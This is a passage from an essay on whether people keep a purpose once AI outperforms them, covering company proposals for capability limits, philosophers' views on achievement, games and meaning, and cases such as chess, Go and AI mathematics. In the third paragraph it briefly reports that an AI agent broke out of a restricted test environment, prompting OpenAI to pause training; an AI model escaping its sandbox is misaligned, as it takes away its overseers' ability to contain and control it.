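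They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. If a model gives the word that comes next a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores the week before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who was unsure perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration has come from using computers more efficiently.

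Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that AI must not go on improving itself without human oversight. But he thinks loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss would also encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so a model could stay within the limit while becoming much more powerful.

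Two fierce competitors agree that they should slow down and have exchanged data that each would normally keep secret, which is more cooperation than you would expect if they were simply racing. OpenAI says that it also paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted test environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't state where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, more bluntly calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

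His verdict may be premature, because setting a limit starts with agreeing on what to measure, and the companies had been discussing that in public for less than two weeks. But even a limit that worked would provide only some of the time that Ord and MacAskill want. A laboratory could pass every threshold by showing that it could monitor its models, and then build a superintelligence before people had begun to decide what to do with it. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the proposal includes no procedure for making that decision.

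## The case that people need to be needed

Suppose a society gets the time it wants and uses it well, so that humanity survives, human values guide the future, and superior minds treat people as equals. People would still have to fill their days, and nobody would need anything they did.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) reports that about once a week since ChatGPT came out, he has frozen with dread at the thought that everyone might someday lose their jobs. He worries less about money than that machines might leave no room for the lives he grew up admiring, those of people who made discoveries or met real needs. He compares today's great mathematicians to Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, who raced to the South Pole just before motors took over. Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship in 1926.

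Lederman comes to think that being first matters less than he had supposed. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse. That seems right, but it helps the pessimist. People still needed Fleming because the alien never cured anybody on Earth, whereas an AI that found the drug first would presumably also hand it out.

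In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave "robot" its modern meaning, the manager of a robot factory promises an end to poverty and degrading labour. His engineer replies that "there was something good in service". Lederman agrees that meeting other people's significant needs makes one's own life go better, so a world without such needs would lose something. The young Karl Marx held a stronger view, as he thought people fully realise their nature by producing what others need. Lederman calls those who think nothing could make up for the loss "hardline pessimists".

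People whose own contributions are small could also lose the sense of being part of a common effort. Lederman describes his work as a little backwater, but he understands enough science and art to feel part of that effort. He doubts he would understand a superintelligence's projects well enough to feel part of them.

People can easily be sentimental about work, which the philosopher John Danaher, quoted by Lederman, calls "bad for most people most of the time". Lederman also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero. This is a good reply to anyone who would keep diseases so that people could be needed, but a pessimist doesn't have to want that. A nurse could be delighted that nobody fell ill any more and still miss the work that had given her days a point.

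### From no jobs to no reason for effort

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In "shallow redundancy", machines do nearly all the paid work, but people still have practical reasons to study, exercise and bring up their children. In "deep redundancy", they have no practical reason to put effort into even those activities.

A woman learning Italian buys a grammar, memorises verbs, makes mistakes with the subjunctive when she talks to people, and after a few years can read novels. Losing her job would not remove her reason to do any of this, because nobody else can learn the language for her. But Bostrom imagines a machine that could put it directly into her brain. He explained in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) that the machine would have to read the state of millions, billions or even trillions of synapses and interpret what they encoded. It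 would then have to work out how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing her personality too much, and alter the synapses accordingly.

If all this worked, she would not need the grammar book, because she would already know what was in it. She would not need to memorise verbs or make embarrassing mistakes either, since both were only ways of learning the language. She might say she enjoyed the classes, but another adjustment to her brain could give her the same enjoyment. She could still choose to learn the slow way, but only because she wanted it to be slow.

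Bostrom makes the same point about exercise, which would lose its practical purpose if microscopic robots kept us fit while we slept. *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Arena Magazine's review of his book, says he finds that people often value things in large part for their usefulness when they think they value them for their own sake.

Deep redundancy depends on technology such as downloading skills, which Bostrom told Bi looks like a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, he said, reading, thinking and talking remain the best methods. People could also refuse to let anyone edit their brains, but that would preserve only the practical reasons for working on oneself. A doctor would still have no patients if an AI could treat people better.

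### The argument in steps

The pessimist's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a purpose only if her effort makes a difference to something worthwhile.
2. AI would achieve every worthwhile thing better than she could.
3. So her effort would make no difference to anything worthwhile.
4. So she would have no purpose.

Some theories of meaning support something like the first premise. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires, among other things, actually producing value in the world, and Bostrom acknowledges that life in his utopia would lack this.

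But "makes a difference" is ambiguous. It could mean that her effort causes something good, or that things go better than they would have gone without her. Many people already don't make a difference in the second sense. If a hospital chooses between two equally good surgeons, its patients will do as well with either, yet nobody thinks the one it hires is operating in vain. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* points out that most people today don't make a unique contribution to the world. The surgeon does make a difference in the first sense, but in that sense the third step does not follow, because a person can still do something that an AI could do better.

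The pessimist can reply that having a superior is different from having an equal. When a surgeon operates even though an AI would have done it more safely, her effort makes a difference by leaving her patient worse off. The first premise needs a small revision to cover this case. If the whole point of an activity is its result, then doing it oneself is pointless when that makes the result worse. This seems correct, and it is enough to make the argument work for most of medicine, engineering and research.

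The second premise is weaker because it reduces everything worthwhile to results that anyone could produce. How much this matters depends on what besides results can make an effort worthwhile.

### Achievement

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her theory that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product need not be valuable. Being at the top of Mount Everest is worth nothing in itself, but climbing it is a great achievement, while taking a helicopter there is not. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement rules out flukes. In Bradford's *Failure*, a man who has never played golf achieves nothing when he swings wildly in the wrong direction and a bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole.

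Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the will and reason, two characteristically human capacities. AI does not threaten this kind of value, because a mountain is just as hard for a person to climb even if a machine could climb it faster. So if achievement can give people a purpose, they can have one without being useful. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued this about games.

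Bradford recognises that the theory has an awkward consequence. It counts washing all your clothes in a basin with a washboard as an achievement, because doing so is difficult. Bradford says you shouldn't bother, partly because you have more reason to pursue more valuable achievements, such as a successful career or raising a family. But AI could remove many of those alternatives, which would strengthen the case for washing clothes by hand. Chess and carpentry would still be better choices because they make more use of reason, though it is a little disappointing that the theory makes hand-washing worth considering.

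AI would also take away part of the value of human achievements. On Bradford's view, an achievement is more valuable when its product is valuable, so finding a cure for cancer is worth more than an equally difficult climb. If AI found the cures, people's achievements could still be valuable for their difficulty, but they would lack the added value of producing a cure.

How much anyone lost would depend on what they were trying to do. Bradford observes that many goals are to do one thing *rather than* another. In a marathon, an elite runner aims to place rather than finish lower down, a keen amateur to match last year's time rather than run slower, and a beginner to run the whole way rather than walk. A machine that ran faster than all of them would not make any of them fail. A mathematician who wants to understand a proof can also still succeed after an AI has found it, but one who wants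 to find it first cannot.

*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) offers a rival theory, on which an achievement's value depends on how hard others would have to work to compete with it. If AI counts as a competitor, almost nothing people do will be a valuable achievement, but if only humans count, AI changes very little. Sport suggests we can leave machines out, since nobody thinks less of a sprinter because cars are faster. This is harder in medicine, because patients care about getting well, whoever cures them.

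### Achievement gaps at work

People would lose some opportunities for achievement long before AI could do everything. Danaher and Sven Nyholm call these losses "achievement gaps". In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) explains that they judge an achievement at work by four things: how valuable its output is, how the worker helped to cause it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. They think automation can weaken the first three.

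An engineer who used to write programs might now approve the ones an AI writes. The programs may be better than ever, but she contributes only her approval, which is worth much less than a program. She also does less to cause the result and puts less effort into it. She may be as free as before to take the job or leave it, but that will hardly make up for these losses.

Scripter replies that this shows only that gaps will appear, not that workers will have fewer opportunities for achievement overall. Automation may create new opportunities, in what he calls "achievement spread" and "achievement swaps". The engineer might use the AI to build something that would once have taken fifty people. Scripter also disputes one of Danaher and Nyholm's examples, a warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route and dares not second-guess it. He thinks workers who become subservient to AI lose autonomy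 rather than achievement.

These criticisms are fair while people and AI still have different strengths. They become much weaker if AI is better at everything, because that would include the new tasks. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, also quoted by Scripter, add that full automation would create "striving gaps". People could no longer rationally *intend* to produce valuable results through their work, so they would lose the trying as well as the success. But Knell and Rüther conclude in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* that life without paid work could be meaningful enough in other ways.

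### Loving things that can do without us

Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007) offers one account of what those other ways might be. She thinks meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them positively. Both parts are necessary. Someone who happily smokes pot all day loves something that isn't worthy of love, while someone with a worthy job may be bored by it. Admiring a worthy thing from a distance isn't enough either. One has to "create it, protect it, promote it, honor it" or actively affirm it in some other way.

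AI would affect these activities differently. Suppose a botanist has devoted her life to saving a rare orchid, and machines then make it perfectly safe. The orchid is as lovely as before, and she loves it no less. She can no longer protect it, but she can still draw it, study it, and take her grandchildren to see it. On Wolf's account, her life could keep much of its meaning, although she might feel that honouring an orchid was a poor substitute for rescuing one.

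Other versions of Wolf's view seem more demanding. Philosophy Break quotes her as saying that people must be "able to do something positive about" what they love. An earlier definition, in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, requires active and "at least somewhat" successful engagement in projects of positive value. It excludes the Blob, who does nothing; the Useless, whose projects are worthless; and the Bankrupt, whose projects fail. A scientist who spends twenty years looking for a cure looks a lot like the Bankrupt if an AI announces one the week before she finishes. A cellist does not, because she can play a sonata well even if a machine plays it better.

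*Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* reads Wolf's definition as requiring a meaningful activity to produce some good beyond its appeal to the person doing it. If so, the cellist may need an audience. But Wolf's own examples of acting out of love include practising the cello and weeding a garden, and neither has to do anyone else much good.

### Replaceable but not pointless

When a friend dies, you go to the funeral. If you stayed at home and sent a robot, you would have missed the funeral, even if the robot gave a more moving speech and comforted the family more skilfully than you could.

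The main objection to the claim that AI would achieve every worthwhile thing better is that some worthwhile things depend partly on who does them. Wolf visits her brother in hospital when he is irritable and in pain, and stays up all night sewing wings on her daughter's butterfly costume. A machine might be better company and would probably sew straighter wings, but she does these things because she loves her brother and her daughter, not because she is the best person available.

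Raising a child is a harder case because the results matter so much. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom imagines a "perfect parent substitute" and says that you might be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the parenting yourself. As Lederman spells out the reasoning, if you would snap at your child and the robot would not, it would be selfish to get in the way.

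Yet Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the places where purpose is more likely to survive. He thinks continuing an existing bond between two people has value, and that replacing one of them would lose this value even if nobody could tell the difference. Whether the child loses anything depends on one's theory of welfare. A hedonist would say she loses nothing if she can't detect the substitute. But if a real relationship with her father is good for her in itself, his clumsy bedtime stories may do her more good than the robot's perfect ones.

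The pessimist can point out that a newborn has no relationship to continue. If the robot feeds and comforts her from the first night, she may grow up attached to the robot. Her father can form a bond by looking after her himself, but he will give her worse care than the robot would. That is a real loss for her, though probably a small one if he is a decent parent. And people have good reason to start relationships, as they do when they make new friends, as well as to continue them.

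A deeper reply is that love depends on need. Friends become close partly by lending each other money, driving each other to hospital and sitting up with each other after a divorce. If machines dealt with every such trouble, there might be fewer friendships to honour. Funerals would also be rare if nobody fell ill. Lederman suggests that helping one another with small things might be worth it even if a robot would do them better. That is plausible for baking a birthday cake, but less so for responding to an emergency.

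So the objection shows that people would still be needed as someone's friend, parent, child or neighbour. They would also still have some duties that nobody else can carry out for them, such as Astral Codex Ten's examples of fasting on Yom Kippur and honouring a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. They may also be needed for a few jobs, such as priest and politician, where Bostrom thinks people might want a human even if a machine had all the same abilities. Those jobs are less secure, because they would last only as long as people kept that preference.

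The objection does not apply to surgery, engineering, the search for cures, or most other work whose point is its result. It applies partly to nursing, since a patient may want a human to hold his hand but will want whoever is best at it to set up his drip. Service to strangers is most at risk, because a stranger usually has no reason to care who helps him. Many people with little family and few friends are useful to strangers every day, by driving a bus or answering an emergency line. They would lose the most, and it is not much comfort to tell them that no machine could replace them as a relative or friend when they have few of either.

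## The case that purpose survives without being needed

Philosophers who are hopeful about life after AI often start with games, because games already give people something to strive for that is of no use to anyone. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. Instead she hits it with a club and is delighted when she takes five strokes rather than six, even though nobody needed the ball to be in the hole.

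### What makes something a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that games share only overlapping family resemblances. Thomas Hurka explains Suits's definition piece by piece in *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by Hurka and John Tasioulas.

A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the goal is to get the ball into the hole. The rules allow only certain means of reaching the goal, which in golf are clubs, and forbid more efficient ones, such as carrying the ball. Players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing, since he would much rather have the machine.

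Suits's title refers to Aesop's fable, in which a grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food, and Suits takes the grasshopper's side. He imagines a utopia where people can instantly have anything they want. One resident could order houses telepathically but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill, which makes his carpentry a game. Suits concludes that people in utopia would spend their lives mainly on games, and that playing them is the highest good.

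This claim seems too strong. Two old friends talking over dinner are not overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and neither is someone listening to a song. Hurka also rejects it, because he thinks many other things are about as valuable. But the reply to the pessimist doesn't depend on it. If even one kind of useless striving is worthwhile for its own sake, people can have a purpose without anyone needing them.

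### Why difficulty might be good

Hurka thinks that difficult activities are good in themselves. One reason is that we call something an achievement largely because it was hard. His former student Gwen Bradford later built her theory on this idea. His other reason comes from Nozick's experience machine. A user may think she is climbing Everest, but she isn't climbing anything. Hurka says she has lost touch with reality in two ways. Her beliefs are false, so she lacks knowledge, and she never reaches her goals, so she lacks achievement. He thinks knowledge is more valuable when one truth explains many others, and similarly that an achievement is more valuable when it requires many smaller ones.

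He offers a simple way to count this. Each goal that someone achieves has one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal she achieves as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are worth seven units. But suppose four small goals serve two larger ones, two each, and those two serve a single goal at the top. The total is then:

(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 7) = 17

An activity's final goal can be worthless in itself. Golf still rates well, and rock, paper, scissors badly, because a good round of golf takes long drives, escapes from bunkers, accurate putts and some planning.

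Hurka admits that the model doesn't explain the value of brute strength, and he is unsure why we admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests. A worse problem is that, under the model, complicating a task can make completing it more valuable. If an office made its clerk complete six varied and tricky procedures to post a letter, posting it that way would be a greater achievement than just sticking on a stamp. Hurka could partly answer this with another good he describes, loving a good thing for what makes it good. An amateur golfer accepts the rules partly because they make golf hard, and she enjoys the challenge. The clerk presumably doesn't. That would make golf better than posting the letter, but it wouldn't show that the clerk's difficulties were worth anything.

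Others explain the value of games differently. Tasioulas thinks the main good in them is play itself. C. Thi Nguyen, whom Hurka (2022) criticises, emphasises the aesthetic experiences that striving gives players. The reply to the pessimist doesn't depend on who is right, since a superintelligence would leave all of these goods in place.

People in Suits's utopia would lose the chance to be useful. Like Bradford, Hurka thinks an achievement is worth more when it produces something good, so we should admire Tiger Woods less than Nelson Mandela. He compares this loss to the absence of compassion for real pain, which G. E. Moore observed could not exist in the best possible world. So a utopia of games would lack something valuable, but might still be better on balance than any world with useful work in it.

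### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom takes on a harder problem, deep redundancy, in which people have no practical reason even to study or exercise. The Independent reports that he answers with "five rings of defence" against futility. He explains the ideas behind them in Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024).

1. Pleasure: technology could make people feel far better than anyone does now. Bostrom finds this point intellectually dull but thinks it might be the most important of all.
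2. The texture of experience: people could take their pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or a deep truth, much as some believers expect to contemplate God in heaven.
3. Activity for its own sake: they could do things as well as experience them.
4. Artificial purpose: they could set themselves goals and, like golfers, include limits on how they may reach them.
5. Cultural entanglement: they would have things to do because of other people's wishes and the traditions they share.

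Pleasure and beautiful experiences might make up for a lack of purpose, but they would not give people a purpose. In his 2024 review of Bostrom's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Matthew Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against lost meaning. If a nurse loses her sense of doing good but feels ecstatic every afternoon, is her life better or worse? A hedonist can answer immediately, but anyone who thinks that several things make a life good needs a way to compare them.

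Bostrom also proposes his own theory of meaning, in which loving and appreciating what is good can make a life meaningful even if that life produces nothing. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. A pessimist can therefore remain one by keeping Metz's theory, in which a meaningful life requires producing value.

Robin Hanson is less interested in Bostrom's exercise. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says he would rather know what far more capable creatures would do, and he doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He adds that Bostrom has imagined eternity for people much like Bostrom himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Other cultures have wanted honour, conquest or countless descendants.

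Hanson may well be right that people would not control AI, but Bostrom asks what they would live for if they did. The point about culture partly helps Bostrom. A society that prized descendants might miss useful work less than one that prized science, because AI can make discoveries for people but cannot take their place as ancestors. A society of conquerors would be harder to satisfy, because conquest requires someone to lose.

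Bostrom expects values to shift. He compares subtle reasons for action, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars hidden by daylight. If nobody had to fight injustice or earn a living, people might notice these "quiet values" and care more about them. That is plausible for someone who cares about her friends but is too busy to write to them. It is less clear that more free time would make someone care about her ancestors if she never had before.

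### Purposes that come from other people

The golfer invented her purpose or adopted one that someone else invented. Other purposes come from what another person wants. Suppose Ben wants Anna to do something herself, and Anna wants Ben to have what he wants. She cannot leave the task to a machine, because then Ben would not get what he wants.

Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky, and gives the example of a person who pledges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest. The example is gimmicky mainly because the person would be sad only to give the climber a purpose. People have other reasons for their ordinary wishes. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gave the example of a couple who want you to write your speech for their wedding yourself rather than leave it to an AI.

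Some of these purposes bind people more firmly than others. A wish lapses if the person no longer has it, as when the couple decide they would prefer the funnier speech. A promise binds the person who made it until the person who received it releases them, which the dead cannot do. If a man promised his late wife that he would read to their daughter in Welsh every night, no machine can keep that promise for him. Traditions that no robot can keep up for us, such as religious fasts, last only as long as people care about them.

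An invented goal can also create real obligations to other people. The result of a village football match makes no difference to the world, but a goalkeeper who stays in bed lets down her ten teammates. People with few relatives or friends can benefit from such obligations too, since teams and choirs take strangers.

But they would have to keep wanting human members. Bostrom expects some AI companions to become very compelling, and he thinks our dislike of the idea may be just a generational prejudice. If people came to prefer the machines, they would have fewer wishes that only another human could fulfil.

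### Danaher's utopia of games

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, argues that people should welcome a life of games. Although some people enjoy their jobs, he thinks the system of paid work is bad for most workers because it is insecure, subjects them to other people's arbitrary power and takes over their thoughts. But automation that abolished bad jobs would also displace people from science and charity. He once hoped that people could keep up by merging with machines, but later doubted that the technology would arrive in time and worried that it might draw everyone back into work. He therefore recommends "withdrawal", which means leaving production, discovery and the relief of suffering largely to machines, and spending our time on family, friends and games.

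Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose. The skills, friendships and disappointments that people find in it are still real. Hurka thinks a trivial goal makes a game less valuable than medicine. Danaher sees triviality as an advantage, because a furniture maker who doesn't have to sell anything can give each joint as much care as it deserves. He also argues that people are freer when they don't have to please employers. He gives less weight to an argument from Hannah Arendt, who ranked spontaneous action among other people above the labour of keeping ourselves alive.

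The argument about craft is only partly right. Customers do make furniture makers hurry, but they also use the chairs, and much of what we mean by a well-made chair is that it will hold someone comfortably for fifty years. A maker whose chairs nobody used might therefore lose the standard that had made her careful. She could use them herself, but then her craft would not be quite as trivial as Danaher's definition requires.

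His moral argument is better. If self-driving cars proved safer, people would have no right to endanger others by insisting on driving. Likewise, someone who would only get in the way of curing a disease ought to step aside. On this argument, people have a duty to leave some fields whether or not they enjoy what they do instead.

In a 2018 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher answers Christopher Yorke's objection that nobody can say what utopia's games would be. Yorke rules out games that cause lasting injury or require lying, and games that people would exhaust by solving them or studying them forever. Danaher replies that medicine could heal boxers' injuries, that bluffing is not lying when everyone expects it, and that a game can entertain people for years before it bores them. He adds that former jobs, such as building houses, would become games by default.

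Danaher suspects that people freed from old needs would quickly find new ones, and might pursue status as urgently as they now pursue money. That would give them plenty of purpose but little of the freedom he wants for them.

### Obstacles one can drop

An obstacle can be serious even if you can drop it whenever you like, though a pessimist might disagree. In utopia, a tired mountaineer could ask a machine to lift her to the summit, just as people can already hire helicopters. Neither would give her what she wants, which is to have climbed the mountain, so being able to give up at any time doesn't make her goal easier to reach.

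Still, a farmer gets up on a wet morning because his family has to eat, while a golfer has to persuade herself to. Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape, and wonders what would happen to people without one. This worry is more about motivation than value, and pilgrimage offers some evidence on it. In *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter*, Levenstrong (2026) notes that fewer than a thousand people finished the Camino de Santiago, an ancient route in Spain, in 1985. Several hundred thousand walked it in 2025, and most of them flew to the start. So many people will choose a hardship even when they could quit and take a bus. But they usually choose it for only a few weeks, and have a life to return to afterward.

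Danger would be harder to preserve than difficulty. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where no machine would rescue anyone, for people who think climbing Everest means little without a real risk of death. Astral Codex Ten likes this idea but asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse and begs for help. Letting her die to protect the meaning of her climb would be very hard to defend. Yet if help always came when she asked, the climb would be much less dangerous than she had wanted. But most worthwhile challenges, such as golf, don't need a risk of death.

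According to the same review, sport probably would not survive perfect prediction. If a computer could predict from a woman's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, few people would bother to watch. Prediction would spoil the suspense, which matters a great deal to spectators, but she would still have to train and lift the weight, and doing so would be just as hard.

### Boredom in very long lives

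In a play by Čapek, an elixir keeps Elina Makropulos at age 42 for three hundred years. She becomes bored and cold, refuses to take any more, and dies. Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay on the play that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her. Some desires, such as hunger, matter only if we are going to stay alive. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us a reason to stay alive, and Williams called these "categorical" desires. If Elina's character never changes, she will eventually run out of categorical desires. If it changes enough to give her new ones, she may have little reason to look forward to the life of the person she becomes.

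The part about change is the weaker half of this argument. A woman of 70 may love things that would have bored her at 20, yet at 20 she had good reason to hope to reach 70. Such gradual change could go on for a long time before the later person seemed like a stranger.

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom adds that some pleasures don't fade with repetition. The 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. Few people would stay alive for tea alone, so the pleasure of tea doesn't replace Williams's categorical desires. But friendship and music also stay enjoyable through a lot of repetition, and they do give people reasons to go on living.

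Williams was writing about living for ever, which an obedient AI would not force on anyone. Someone who became bored after five thousand years could choose to stop living then, and that possibility is hardly a reason to fear the first five hundred.

### Changing people so that they feel a purpose

If people did feel bored or useless, technology might remove the feeling. Some people describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that an advanced enough society could produce that sense of meaning on demand. This could solve the problem or just hide it, depending on what the technology changes in people.

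Suppose a nurse's patients no longer need her. Doctors could make her believe that she still saves lives. That would effectively put her in Nozick's experience machine, and she would probably be horrified if she found out. Or they could leave her beliefs alone and give her a constant feeling of significance, as strong when she stared at a wall as when she held her grandson. She would not be deceived about any fact, but the feeling would no longer help her tell worthwhile days from wasted ones. A hedonist could approve of either treatment, because both would make her happy. Anyone who thinks that a purpose must be an end her efforts really serve should say that both hide the problem.

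The doctors could instead make her care more about her grandson and her garden. That would give her things to do, and she could still want to do them while knowing exactly how the doctors had changed her. People already try something similar when they take up a hobby after retiring and hope they will come to care about it. If what she comes to care about is worth caring about, this looks like a solution. But the same technology could make her care just as much about counting grains of sand. It can supply the love in Wolf's account of meaning, but not an object that deserves that love. A government could also use the technology to quiet people who had a good reason to complain.

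Astral Codex Ten's most extravagant suggestion is that a bored utopian could forget who she was and live as Napoleon for a century, with struggles that felt completely real. On Hurka's account, she would gain very little from winning at Austerlitz, because there would be no battle and no French army. She would achieve more if the other soldiers were real people who had also signed up, because she would have beaten actual opponents.

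### Too much meaning

In his talk at DeepMind, Cowen predicted the opposite problem, "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time", because people will have to rebuild every human institution around AI. He considers this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken, and he isn't sure people will do it well. He cites Buffalo, New York, as a warning, because he thinks its buildings from before 1940 are gorgeous and its later ones terrible. He also expects the institutional changes to be slow, since Americans took forty years to make the best use of electricity. He foresees many jobs in gathering data for AI, running experiments, and helping other countries adopt AI in ways they can accept.

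Cowen is mostly describing a period in which people are still needed. He allows that in some very distant future they might have little to do but play the flute and pet sheep, so he postpones the pessimist's problem without solving it. How long people stay needed depends on how soon AI can do the rebuilding too. One of his predictions would hold even after that. He expects AI to become better than people at debating which institutions have legitimate authority, but he doesn't think people will let it decide the question for them. That seems right, because citizens cannot delegate their consent to being governed as they might delegate the design of a tax system.

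He also infers meaning from drama rather easily. He says he is working much harder because of AI, and that an 18-year-old would have to work hard now to avoid falling behind. But someone working that hard could be exhausted and still wonder what the work was for.

Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, thinks it is a mistake to look to the future for meaning, because meaning exists only here and now. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn for the better that averts disaster.) He calls hope a "dysfunctional ploy" that blinds us to the world we have, so we might be better off if superintelligence left us nothing to look forward to. He also thinks that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy their coworkers' company but not the tasks, and they might be happier in an improved version of village life.

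This is more convincing about meaning than about purpose. An evening with friends can be meaningful when nothing comes of it, but a purpose always concerns the future, even if only the next few hours. A gardener who plants bulbs in October is thinking about April. Looking forward to the flowers is part of what she enjoys, and she can do it while still paying attention to the soil.

Chapman's most optimistic claim is that new meanings always spring up to replace lost ones. His examples include love affairs that no longer seem important and public controversies that everyone has forgotten. But most of the people who got over these things still had jobs or families who relied on them, so their recovery is weak evidence about how people would fare if they lost every practical use at once.

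## What happened where machines overtook people

Machines have already overtaken people in a few activities, and many people have lost their work for other reasons. None of these people has lived alongside a superintelligence, but their experience is some evidence about whether people stop caring about an activity once nobody needs them to do it.

### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, and for about twenty years nobody has had a realistic chance against the best programs. Yet *Science After Super Intelligence* (Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, Nautilus, 2026) reports that more people play chess now than ever before, that Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and that tournament attendance has grown. Grandmasters use the programs as coaches but still choose their own moves in tournaments.

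The membership figure counts accounts rather than regular players, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy probably led many people to sign up. Still, chess grew while machines were becoming far better at it than people, which is hard to explain if people enjoy only what they do better than machines. This supports the philosophers who think games can give people a purpose.

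Chess is an easy test for them, though. Chess moves have no practical use, so the machines had no useful work to take away. Players also kept their human rivals and audiences. An ordinary club player was never going to beat Kasparov, and a program that could beat him made little difference to her games at the club.

The mechanical watch, another of Kempes and Krakauer's examples, is a better test, because people did need watches. In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch that kept far better time than any mechanical one. The Swiss industry nearly collapsed, then recovered by making intricate watches that people buy to admire. The craft still had a purpose for the watchmakers who remained, but the industry had lost around two-thirds of its jobs by the mid-1980s.

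The Go player Lee Sedol reacted differently from most chess players. He lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. AI may not have been his only reason for retiring, because he had also fallen out with the Korean players' association over its fees.

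Lee lost the chance to be the best at Go. Pessimists about purpose describe a somewhat different loss, that of being needed, but nobody had needed Lee's moves before AlphaGo either. Champions are more likely than amateurs to care about being the best, so the people at the top of a field may suffer most when machines overtake it.

Most Go professionals kept playing, and they got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three co-authors analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. They also recorded when each game first departed from every earlier game in the data. After superhuman programs appeared, players made significantly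 better decisions. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

Players surely copied some of these moves from the programs, so the study is weaker evidence of human originality than its title might suggest. But it counts against the fear that people would stop trying to improve at something they could no longer win. Lee's complaint was about enjoyment, which the study did not measure.

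### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than chess, because mathematicians thought of themselves as discovering things nobody would otherwise know. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three a year, none solved with AI. In 2026 there were 13, all solved with AI, although they include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is not a theorem.

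AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry in May and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra in July. In the autumn it settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind much of computer science. It also became good at the ordinary problems that come up in mathematicians' research. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that for seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution, usually for tens or hundreds of dollars a problem.

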